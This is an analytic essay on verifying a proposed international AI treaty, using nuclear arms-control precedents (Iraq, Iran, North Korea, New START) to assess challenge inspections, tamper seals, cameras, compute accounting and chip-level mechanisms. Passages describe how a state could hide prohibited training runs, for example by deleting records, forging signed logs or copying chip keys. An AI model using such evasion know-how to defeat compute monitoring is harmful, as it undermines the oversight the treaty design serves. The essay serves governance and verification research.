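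The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, closes a similar gap. *On-Site Inspections*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that a state can strike an inspector off the approved list, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. The state can't remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of an inspection, and it must issue visas within 48 hours of an application or on the team's arrival. The host still makes the final decision on access.

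### Twenty-four days in the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama promised that inspectors would have access "where necessary, when necessary". The Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* says this meant access within 24 days if five parties to the deal agreed, under an arrangement lasting 15 years.

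The deal, set out in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), required the IAEA to tell Iran why it suspected undeclared nuclear work at a site and ask for an explanation before requesting access. It set no deadline for Iran's reply. If the explanation did not satisfy the IAEA, it could request access in writing. Iran and the IAEA then had 14 days from the request to agree on a visit or another way of settling the matter. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the eight parties had 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes, and Iran had 3 more days to carry it out.

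The 24-day limit in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was easy to measure, but what Iran had to do by the end of it may have been unclear. The deal required Iran to implement the "necessary means" of resolving the IAEA's concerns, which did not have to include opening the site. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a US think tank, noted that the deal's Joint Commission could only "advise" on those means, which suggested that the powers would not dictate Iran's actions by themselves.

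When the deal began, Iran, China and Russia together could not block a decision under the five-vote rule, because the three Western European governments, the European Union and the United States held five votes. After the United States withdrew in 2018, only four Western votes remained, so Iran could have blocked a decision with just the support of China and Russia.

Nuclear inspectors can tolerate some delay because uranium leaves particles that they may detect long after the equipment has gone. Computing leaves no such residue, so in 24 days the operator of the hall with a thousand H100s in the earlier example could finish a training run at MIRI's prohibited level and delete the records before inspectors entered. The operator could also remove the hall's 125 servers in a few lorries.

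### The 24-hour rule in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft would allow much less time. The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out the procedure in *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*. A party can request an inspection, or the verifying body's analysts can raise a suspicion. The Executive Council then decides whether the information is credible enough. Once the body calls the inspection, the host has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Searching people matters more at a data centre than at a chemical plant, because a drive holding a model's weights can fit in a pocket.

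The two published versions of the draft differ on how the Council would approve an inspection. The website version requires only a majority. The longer paper by Scher and colleagues requires consensus, which would let an accused member veto an inspection of itself. The majority rule would make a difference only after other states joined, because a majority of the Council's two initial members is both of them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state has no vote, and the inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

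The draft also allows delay before the 24 hours begin, because it sets no deadline for the Council to decide. The host and the requesting party must both approve the inspectors. The verifying body would keep lists of approved inspectors, but the article does not stop a host from withdrawing its approval after an inspection is called.

No party would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless a majority of the Council changed this limit. The cap is easy to apply, since refusing a twenty-first inspection would not be a breach, but it is low for a large country. The 2,500 chips missing from the register in the earlier example could be spread across 100 rooms, with 25 in each. India receives about 20 routine OPCW inspections in a normal year, at plants whose locations it has already declared.

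### New START, 2022 and 2023

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried, which satellites cannot see. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection.

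Russia said that sanctions, closed airspace and visa restrictions stopped its inspectors from reaching the United States, and that resuming inspections would give Washington a one-sided advantage. It relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol that let a party temporarily exempt facilities from inspection in exceptional cases. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling.

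On 31 January 2023, after almost six months, the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty. Both of its grounds were procedural: Russia had refused inspections, and it had not met in the treaty's consultative commission within the required time. The department could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2022, though it thought Russia was probably under it by the end of the year.

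Nobody disputed that the inspections had stopped, but an automatic trigger would still have required someone to judge whether the case was exceptional under the exemption clause. Drafters could avoid this by limiting an exemption to one named site for a fixed number of days. The travel dispute is harder to prevent through drafting. If one side really can't get its inspectors into the other's country, a rule that penalises only the state that refuses entry to its sites would favour the state that controls the airspace.

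The American finding triggered no automatic penalty. Three weeks later, President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits, and the United States then began withholding its own data.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2004

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) carried out inspections alongside the IAEA, and trade sanctions were to last until Iraq complied. In Resolution 707 of August 1991, the Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", so Iraq had no formal right to managed access.

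Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. In September officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents about the nuclear programme. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks, and the team that eventually entered found nothing. Iraq was hiding serious violations at the time, and did not admit until 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents.

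In June 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, accepted a form of managed access, in which only a small group of inspectors would enter sites that Iraq called sensitive. Disputes continued, and in June 1997 Iraq again kept teams out of sites they had chosen. The Security Council's response took three resolutions:

- Resolution 1115, which the Council adopted unanimously on 21 June 1997, condemned the refusals. It stated the Council's "firm intention" to impose measures on the officials responsible unless UNSCOM advised that Iraq was in substantial compliance.
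- Resolution 1134 of 23 October named the measure, a ban on travel by those officials. The Council intended to impose it if UNSCOM reported noncompliance, or if UNSCOM's report due on 11 April 1998 did not confirm compliance. Ten members voted in favour, while China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained.
- Resolution 1137 of 12 November, again unanimous, imposed the ban. By then Iraq had also ordered UNSCOM's American inspectors to leave.

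Under Resolution 1134, UNSCOM's silence in April would have counted against Iraq, so Iraq could not have escaped the penalty by keeping the inspectors uncertain. But the Council had only stated an intention to act, and it still had to vote again. Under Resolution 1137, the ban would end automatically one day after UNSCOM's chairman reported that inspectors had full access. The Council imposed the ban 144 days after its first warning, and Iraq expelled the American inspectors the day after the vote.

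Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned from UNSCOM, made similar claims. American officials said that the eavesdropping had supported the inspectors' work. Both accounts could be true. The security services suspected of hiding weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so intercepted messages could help to locate either the weapons or him. Iraq's complaint had some basis, although Iraq had begun obstructing inspections years before the reported eavesdropping.

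In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, persuaded Iraq to open eight presidential sites by agreeing that diplomats would accompany the inspectors. Iraq cut back its cooperation in August and ended it in October. The inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons. In autumn 2004, under Charles Duelfer, the group reported that it had found no stockpiles beyond a small number of old chemical munitions, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. Duelfer also thought that Saddam had hoped to revive the programmes once sanctions ended, and had wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still be armed. An automatic penalty for obstruction would have hit Iraq both in 1992, when it had a secret biological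 programme, and in 1997, when it had no stockpiles, because inspectors had much the same evidence of obstruction in both years.

### Inspecting a data centre

Besides counting chips, inspectors could install cameras to confirm that none are removed, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder. One method is compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a record of every job, inspectors verify a sample, and the operator then shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a banned run.

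A banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed. A site with a thousand H100s supplies 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the host explains 80 per cent of them and keeps the rest secret, the 432,000 hidden hours are not enough for a banned run at that speed. But at 70 per cent of peak, a run needs only about 397,000 hours, and the host could have completed one. Negotiators would have to agree on the assumed speed in advance so that a clerk could do this calculation.

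It also becomes much stricter as sites grow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could supply enough chip-hours for a banned run in four to six hours, so its operator would have to disclose almost everything to pass.

Some secrets deserve protection. A company's model weights may have been very expensive to produce, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Operators also owe confidentiality to customers, whose questions and documents are processed on the same chips. A government may be using part of the building for intelligence or weapons work unrelated to the treaty. Scher and colleagues would let the most sensitive facilities rely more on technical monitoring and give foreign inspectors access to less of the building.

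None of these secrets justifies hiding how many chips are in a room or how they are connected. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and only slow links to everything else, which is enough to answer users' questions but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check this layout without reading any code. At MIRI's low limit, the layout would only slow a cheat down, since one group at half speed could complete a banned run in about six months. Rerunning the work to check it would expose more, so Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that both sides trust, which they say would be difficult.

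John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop about trial inspections at government sites, from which he concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. These were cooperative exercises in the inspectors' own country, but his conclusion supports having a short list of things that a host may never cover. With such a list, a treaty could define refusal by what the inspectors can record.

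| What happens at the data centre | What the team can record | What the host could still argue |
|---|---|---|
| The team has no visas or transport when the 24 hours end | Its arrival time and its requests | That a storm or strike held everyone up |
| Guards keep the team outside the hall after the deadline | The time and the location | That the building is outside the treaty |
| The host forbids counting chips or tracing cables in one room | The room number and the missing count | Very little, if these are on the list |
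| The host removes or switches off machines after notice | Changes in power use, empty racks, vehicles leaving | That the equipment had failed |
| The host hides code and customer data but offers usage records | What it covered and what it offered | That the records answer the question |

The treaty could count the first four as refusals, with a few fixed exceptions such as an airport closure. In the last case, the host might be using managed access properly, so a person would have to judge whether its records were good enough. An operator could erase the records in minutes from another city, so even 24 hours' notice would be too long. Equipment already inside the building would have to keep a copy that the host could not reach.

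## Broken seals and interrupted monitoring

After inspectors count the chips in a hall and leave, they need a way to know months later that nothing has changed. Nuclear inspectors call this *continuity of knowledge*. If they weigh a cask of spent fuel, seal it and find the seal intact two years later, they can rely on the old weight without opening the cask.

ESARDA (2021), the European association for research on nuclear safeguards, explains that seals and surveillance become more important as a plant's stock and throughput grow, because measuring material in and out becomes less likely to reveal a loss. The same is true of data centres. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1 per cent error in 90 days of records could hide almost four training runs at the prohibited level in MIRI's draft.

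### The IAEA's seals and cameras

The IAEA has used its standard metal seal since the 1960s. An inspector threads a wire around the item to be closed, such as a container or hatch, and snaps the ends inside a coin-sized copper and brass capsule. Each capsule has unique marks inside. On a later visit, the IAEA explains, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff check its identity. To replace the seal with a matching copy, a host would have to reproduce marks it cannot see without opening the original.

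The IAEA is gradually replacing the metal seals with a newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, that inspectors can check on the spot with a handheld reader. This would matter for an automatic trigger because an inspector could certify a break on the day of the visit instead of waiting for a result from headquarters.

The IAEA often backs up its metal seals with a fibre-optic one called COBRA. Closing a COBRA seal cuts some of its fibres at random, so light shone through the cable makes a pattern unique to that seal. IAEA photographs help inspectors recognise the pattern later. Metal and COBRA seals need no power, but they cannot show when somebody opened them. Electronic seals record when they are opened. The latest electronic model was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency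 Safeguards* (2025).

The IAEA checked 25,600 seals in 2022, 26,000 in 2023 and about 25,800 in 2024. In 2024 it also had 1,359 cameras in use or ready at 231 facilities and could collect data remotely from 167 facilities. Remote collection lets staff in Vienna notice a dead sensor without waiting for the next inspection. Remote equipment also helped inspectors keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine when the war limited their access.

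The IAEA does not appear to publish how many seals it finds damaged by accident. It reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but it calculates this by dividing system failures by uses. The figure would not include a metal seal crushed by a forklift.

### What a broken seal proves

A broken seal means that inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge. They can no longer assume that what they measured earlier is still there, or that a machine they left switched off has stayed off. They cannot tell from the seal who broke it, why, or what happened before they came back. The person responsible might be a technician, a thief or a foreign saboteur.

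Suppose inspectors seal the network ports in a hall with a thousand H100s and find one seal broken 90 days later. If the seal is passive, they can't tell whether it was broken an hour ago or almost three months ago. The hall could have completed three prohibited training runs in that time, but a technician may also have broken the seal that morning to replace a faulty cable. An electronic seal would narrow the possibilities by recording how long the port was open. If it was open for ten hours, the hall could have supplied only 10,000 chip-hours, less than 2 per cent of what a prohibited run needs when the chips run at half their peak speed.

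After a seal is broken, inspectors can reweigh a cask of nuclear material or recount the chips in a data centre, then put on a new seal. But a recount cannot show what the chips computed while monitoring was interrupted, so that gap in the record may be permanent even if no chips are missing.

### Yongbyon, December 2002

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and the IAEA used seals and cameras to confirm that they stayed idle. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of having a secret uranium-enrichment programme and suppliers stopped the fuel-oil shipments that the country received in return for the freeze.

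On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the reactor, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA urged North Korea not to act alone. Between 22 and 24 December North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras, including those at a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The government expelled the inspectors a week later and announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

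It was clear without an investigation that North Korea had cut the seals. The uncertainty was about the rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed them all, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. An automatic penalty in December 2002 would have fallen on a state that was moving towards a weapon, although its letter of 12 December had already given other governments most of the warning that the cut seals did.

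Inspectors worked in North Korea again from 2007 to 2009 but have had no access since. Anna Erickson, a nuclear engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes that outsiders now depend on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. Without access, the IAEA could not confirm in 2024 what was happening at the Yongbyon nuclear facilities.

### Natanz, January 2006

Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend its enrichment work, and the IAEA had sealed the idle equipment. On 3 January 2006 Iran notified the IAEA that it would resume research. A week later, Iranian staff removed seals at the Natanz enrichment site and two related locations with IAEA inspectors present. The seals had covered centrifuge parts, manufacturing equipment and two cylinders of uranium gas.

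Inspectors were present when Iran removed the seals, so they knew the date and what was behind them. They kept their knowledge of past activity and lost only the assurance that the equipment would stay idle. Iran started enriching small quantities of uranium the following month.

The suspension was also voluntary. Removing the seals broke a political promise that the IAEA's Board had repeatedly urged Iran to keep, but Iran had not accepted it as a permanent legal duty. A trigger worded simply as "the removal of a seal" would have applied equally to this and to the events at Yongbyon. Treaty drafters would have to specify which seals the host must leave alone, and whether it may remove a seal after giving notice.

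### Iran's cameras, 2021 and 2022

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, IAEA cameras watched the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts. Iran stopped applying the deal's monitoring measures in February 2021, in response to American sanctions. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions.

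On 23 June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj. Iran, which blamed Israel, removed the four IAEA cameras there. In September inspectors found one camera destroyed, with its storage unit missing, and another badly damaged. The attack could explain the damage and perhaps the missing unit, but Iran had an obvious opportunity to remove the recordings. The IAEA could establish that it had lost the footage but not whether Iran had destroyed it. It did not get new cameras into the workshop until December.

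Iran began openly disconnecting monitoring equipment in June 2022, on the day the IAEA's Board criticised it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Within days, 27 cameras installed under the deal had stopped working, while about 40 required by Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement kept running. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, warned that within three or four weeks his staff would be unable to piece together what had happened while the cameras were off.

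War then interrupted the monitoring more completely. After attacks on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA stopped verification and withdrew its inspectors. In February 2026, Iran replied to a request for access by calling the normal application of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). Iran may be using the attacks as an excuse, but they also made inspections dangerous. A clerk could certify that monitoring had stopped but could not determine whether Iran could reasonably have restored it.

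### Announced removal, unexplained damage and covert tampering

When a state announces by letter that it will remove a seal, there is no dispute about who removed it or when. Inspectors who attend can also record what was behind it. Any remaining dispute is about whether the state had the right to remove the seal and what it plans to do with the equipment. An announced removal is therefore easy to certify, but it may be lawful, for example when an operator needs to repair a machine.

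Damage to seals and monitoring equipment can remain unexplained, as at Karaj. A treaty could make the host responsible for every seal on its territory, whatever the cause of the damage, but a saboteur could then put an innocent state in breach. If the treaty excused sabotage, the host could claim sabotage whenever a recording went missing.

Covert tampering is meant to leave no evidence. Someone might open a seal and replace it with a perfect copy, or show a camera an old picture of the room. A trigger based on broken seals catches open defiance, accidents and clumsy tampering, but it misses covert tampering that succeeds. None of the events in North Korea or Iran is known to have been covert tampering, but successful cases would not appear in the record, so the record cannot show how common they are.

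Drafters could reduce the ambiguity by requiring a host to call the verifying body before opening any seal, and to keep the equipment closed until an inspector arrives or a working camera is monitoring it. Opening a seal without that call would then be a breach, whatever the host's purpose. The rule would need to allow for emergencies, such as a fire behind a sealed door.

### Monitoring AI chips in 2026

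Article VII of MIRI's draft lists six methods that the verifying body may use at declared data centres. Some of the methods are much closer to ready than others.

| Method in the draft | Readiness in late 2026 | Interruption that a clerk could record |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Available | The host sends an inspector away |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Available | The pictures stop, or the camera's seal is broken |
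| Measurements of power, heat and network traffic | Meters exist, but using them to expose a deceptive owner needs research | A meter stops reporting |
| Mechanisms on the chip, including remote switch-off | Partly available, but not secure enough against a government | A chip misses a scheduled report |
| The operator's declarations of what its chips are doing | Available | A log is missing or has a gap |
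| Rerunning declared work to check those declarations | Needs research and a data centre that both sides trust | Little, since somebody must judge whether the results match |

The IAEA puts seals on its own cameras because it expects that someone might interfere with them, so calling a camera "tamper-proof" is optimistic. Keeping inspectors on site is expensive but has precedent. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

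Sealed network monitors could come into use fairly soon. To enforce the draft's bandwidth limits, the verifying body could put a sealed device on the cables leaving a group of chips and seal any unused ports. Scher and Thiergart think such limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. However, cables and chips fail regularly in large data centres, so seals would often have to be opened for repairs, and each of these repairs would need a visit or a camera.

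A meter or camera can also digitally sign each record with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the record since. If the device numbers its records, a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 shows that one is missing. Digital signatures are in everyday use, but they do not guarantee that a measurement is accurate. An operator could route power around the meter, or extract the key and forge the whole log. The host can also destroy records that stay in the building, as may have happened at Karaj.

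Some AI chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running. Nvidia sells this as part of "confidential computing", which isolates a customer's code and data from the machine's owner. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government that would have physical possession of them for years. The same weakness affects proposals for a chip to prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. If someone copies the chip's key, another computer can answer in its place.

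A tamper-evident enclosure would make it harder to tamper with an AI chip unnoticed. Banks already keep encryption keys in small devices that erase the keys if someone cuts into the case. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off hundreds of watts of heat and needs fast connections to other chips. One research proposal, FlexHEG, would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that might destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with.

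Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That time has passed. A year after the estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip-level mechanisms. Drawing on work by Aarne and colleagues, they thought mechanisms that could resist a government cheating in secret were still two to five years away, so late 2027 at the earliest. Less secure versions might take only months. For the next few years, a treaty would probably have to rely on inspectors, cameras, cables and ordinary seals.

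### Twenty false alarms a year

As a hypothetical example, suppose that inspectors put 20,000 seals on ports, racks and cameras in fifty states, and that 0.1 per cent of the seals break by accident each year. Inspectors would find about 20 accidental breaks a year. If they also found one seal that a state had tampered with, a penalty for every broken seal would punish accidents in about 20 of 21 cases.

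Counting alarms would not expose the cheat either, because chance alone would make the yearly total vary between about 12 and 29. Even five extra alarms would not stand out.

Several breaks in one state would be better evidence of tampering than a single break. If each state has 400 seals, it should expect one accidental break every two and a half years, and its chance of three or more in a single year is about 0.8 per cent. But with fifty states, at least one honest state would reach three in roughly one year out of three. A purely automatic trigger would therefore need a higher threshold, and a state could then deliberately break a few seals each year without reaching it.

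A second device helps more. Suppose each seal has its own camera, which also fails by accident at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, and the two kinds of failure are unrelated. Inspectors would then expect both devices at the same spot to fail by accident in the same year only about once in fifty years, so a double failure would be strong evidence of tampering. But a fire or a power cut can disable both at once. At Karaj, all the cameras were in the same workshop at the time of the attack.

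## How the IAEA has turned reporting failures into findings of noncompliance

IAEA inspectors can record that a state turned them away or left a site off its list, but the Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, decides whether the state has broken its *safeguards agreement*. This agreement sets out what the state must declare and open to inspection. The Board's formal decision that a state has broken it is called a *finding of noncompliance*. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA Safeguards*, counted six states that the IAEA had reported to the UN Security Council for noncompliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material, but the Board made no finding against either.

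### Article XII.C and paragraph 19

The procedure comes from Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding charter.

1. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the director-general.
2. The director-general passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board calls on the state to put right at once any noncompliance that it finds has occurred.
4. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
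5. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The IAEA's members may also suspend the state's rights of membership.

The first four steps are compulsory, but the Board has discretion in the third because it must *find* noncompliance, which the Statute does not define. Each Board member has one vote, and a majority of those present and voting decides. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, so if only 24 attended and all of them voted, 13 could make the finding. The report to the Security Council is therefore automatic only once the Board has voted to find noncompliance.

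The safeguards agreements add a second legal basis. All members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons sign agreements based on a 1972 model. Paragraph 19 of the model lets the Board report a state if the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board can therefore report a state without proof that it took material for a bomb. Carlson, drawing on an American review of the negotiations, explains that the drafters thought such proof would rarely be available.

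The state has some protection, because the Board must weigh how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson thinks the Board should apply the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. The Board then could not conclude that uranium was meant for a weapon just because it does not know what the uranium was for. Before making a finding, the Board can also use paragraph 18 to order the state to take any step that is "essential and urgent" for verification, and a refusal then counts against the state.

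A clause copied from paragraph 19 would apply very often in an AI treaty, because a single broken seal can leave inspectors unable to rule out a banned training run. The treaty's council could then make a finding after almost any gap in monitoring, and the outcome would depend on what reassurance the council accepted.

Experts disagree about how serious a breach must be to count as noncompliance. Carlson reserves the term for a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the agreement's purpose, because the IAEA is supposed to report noncompliance to the Security Council. He thinks a refusal to cooperate can qualify even without a finding of diversion. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, sets a lower threshold in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. He would include any failure to declare nuclear material that lasted for an extended period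 or that the state deliberately concealed. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, doubts that a definition would settle much, since governments would argue over how to apply it in ambiguous cases, and concludes that the process cannot be made "machine-like and automatic".

### Special inspections

When routine visits do not settle a question, the IAEA can ask for a *special inspection*, which may cover places the state never declared. The Board confirmed this right in February 1992, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme, but said it expected such inspections only on "rare occasions". The Washington Institute, a US think tank, complains that some people have since treated special inspections as a good option in theory that never needs to be used.

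Special inspections have been rare. Findlay reports that a former IAEA lawyer recalled three before 1991, all at declared sites. Romania's new government invited one in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993. The IAEA cannot carry out a special inspection without the host's consent, but a refusal gives the Board a dated event to act on.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement. It concluded one in April 1992, nearly five years late. The dates alone were enough to establish this breach in 1987, but the IAEA polices only safeguards agreements, and the NPT, as Findlay notes, has no compliance mechanism of its own. In September 1991 the Board passed a resolution urging North Korea to conclude the agreement.

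North Korea submitted its first declaration on 4 May 1992, ahead of schedule, but it was incomplete. Inspectors began work three weeks later and analysed the declared plutonium. The date of its irradiation in a reactor did not match the declaration, which suggested at least one earlier round of reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel. Inspectors also learned of two undeclared waste sites at Yongbyon that might hold residue from that reprocessing.

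Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director-general, gave North Korea several chances to correct the record. He told his chief inspector at Yongbyon to ask officials there to declare the waste sites. In December 1992 he requested "visits" to the sites, avoiding the more provocative term "special inspections". North Korea had already kept some inspectors out of Yongbyon facilities in September, and in February 1993 it refused a formal request for a special inspection.

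The Board met behind closed doors on 22 February. The United States showed members satellite images of a trench running from the reprocessing laboratory to an underground tank, the first time the Board had seen a government's intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia were reluctant to order a special inspection, but on 25 February the Board unanimously adopted a resolution ordering one. The resolution noted "significant inconsistencies" and described access as essential and urgent, the terms used in paragraph 18. It did not accuse North Korea of noncompliance, which probably made unanimity easier to reach.

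On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Blix reported noncompliance on 31 March, this time using that word, and the next day the Board made its finding by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. China and Libya voted against, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. The finding came almost 11 months after the declaration and five weeks after the resolution that had left out the word "noncompliance". Blix notified the Security Council on 6 April.

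The Council's first response was a statement of concern. In May it adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply but, because of Chinese opposition, did not demand it. In June 1994, 14 months after the finding, the Board suspended non-medical technical assistance to the country because it had unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that hindered inspectors. North Korea left the IAEA three days later. Inspectors never resolved the discrepancies in its first declaration, even during the freeze at Yongbyon.

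The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country tested a nuclear weapon and 13 and a half years after the Board had reported the country to the Council. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, blames mainly China, which feared that harsh sanctions would bring down the regime, send refugees across the border and leave an American ally next door. The Board had acted within a year, and a quicker finding would have met the same obstacle in the Council.

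### Iran, 2002 to 2006

An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors saw it the following February. Iran argued that it had not yet been obliged to declare the plant. Under the old version of a rule called Code 3.1, a state had to report a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. The IAEA had since changed the rule to require notice as soon as a state planned a facility, and Findlay reports that Iran was the only state subject to the rule that had not accepted the change. Iran's argument had some merit for the building, but it did not apply to the uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, which Iran had imported without reporting it.

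Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, reported these failures to the Board in June 2003. The United States pressed him to call them noncompliance, but he declined. His fuller report of 10 November described a long pattern of concealment by Iran, "with resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with the safeguards agreement. He also wrote that there was no evidence to date linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme, which infuriated Washington.

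ElBaradei chose the word "breach" deliberately, after the IAEA's lawyers advised him that it meant the same as "noncompliance" and that he could use either. A finding of noncompliance obliges the Board to go to the Security Council, and he did not want to give the Board's American-led group a word that would start that process. American forces had invaded Iraq that March, and he feared that Iran, if pressed too hard, would follow North Korea out of the NPT. Because a finding of noncompliance led automatically to the Security Council, governments fought over whether to use the word.

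In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol, and they indicated that the Board could then settle the matter itself. The Board's resolution that November therefore used the terms "failures" and "breaches" but made no finding of noncompliance. A second deal with the Europeans in November 2004 postponed that finding again.

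The second deal collapsed in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas needed for enrichment. On 24 September the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1 (Venezuela), with 12 abstentions. The finding rested on the breaches that ElBaradei had reported 22 months earlier, but Iran had since resumed conversion and the Europeans had lost patience.

China and Russia still opposed going to the Security Council, so the sponsors removed the referral from the resolution. The Statute sets no time limit for reporting, so the Board was able to postpone deciding on the timing and content of its report. On 4 February 2006, a few weeks after Iran had removed seals at Natanz, the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The referral came a little over four months after the finding of noncompliance. The first sanctions followed ten months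 later, 37 months after ElBaradei's November 2003 report.

Goldschmidt thinks those months were decisive. In November 2003 Iran had no working plant to make the gas and no working centrifuge plant, and by early 2006, he argues, nobody could force it back to that position. But he also says the Council's sanctions were very limited for almost ten years and did not stop the programme, so it is hard to be confident that the same sanctions would have worked earlier. The delay also helped inspectors, because Iran acted as though the Additional Protocol were in force until the Board referred it to the Council.

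The referral did not settle the facts either. In August 2007 Iran agreed to a plan for answering the remaining questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), but the IAEA did not issue its final assessment of them until December 2015, more than ten years after the finding.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The Board found Iran in noncompliance again on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had detected traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and since 2019 Iran had not given explanations the IAEA considered credible. The Board cited paragraph 19 as well as Article XII.C, and again put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined.

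Iran then suspended cooperation. The IAEA (2025) reported that by that November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Kitsell, 2025) records that the British ambassador introduced a further resolution that month on behalf of the four Western governments leading the effort. War broke out again in February 2026. In June the Board called access and information "essential and urgent", the phrase it had used for North Korea in 1993. AP reported that 21 members voted in favour, 3 voted against and 10 abstained, while one could not vote because it was behind with its dues.

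The board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. Twenty-three members voted for the referral, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained, according to diplomats cited in Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) also quotes the American ambassador, Wells Griffith, who said on behalf of the four sponsors that Iran had to answer for its "refusal to abide by its safeguards obligations", which were "not optional".

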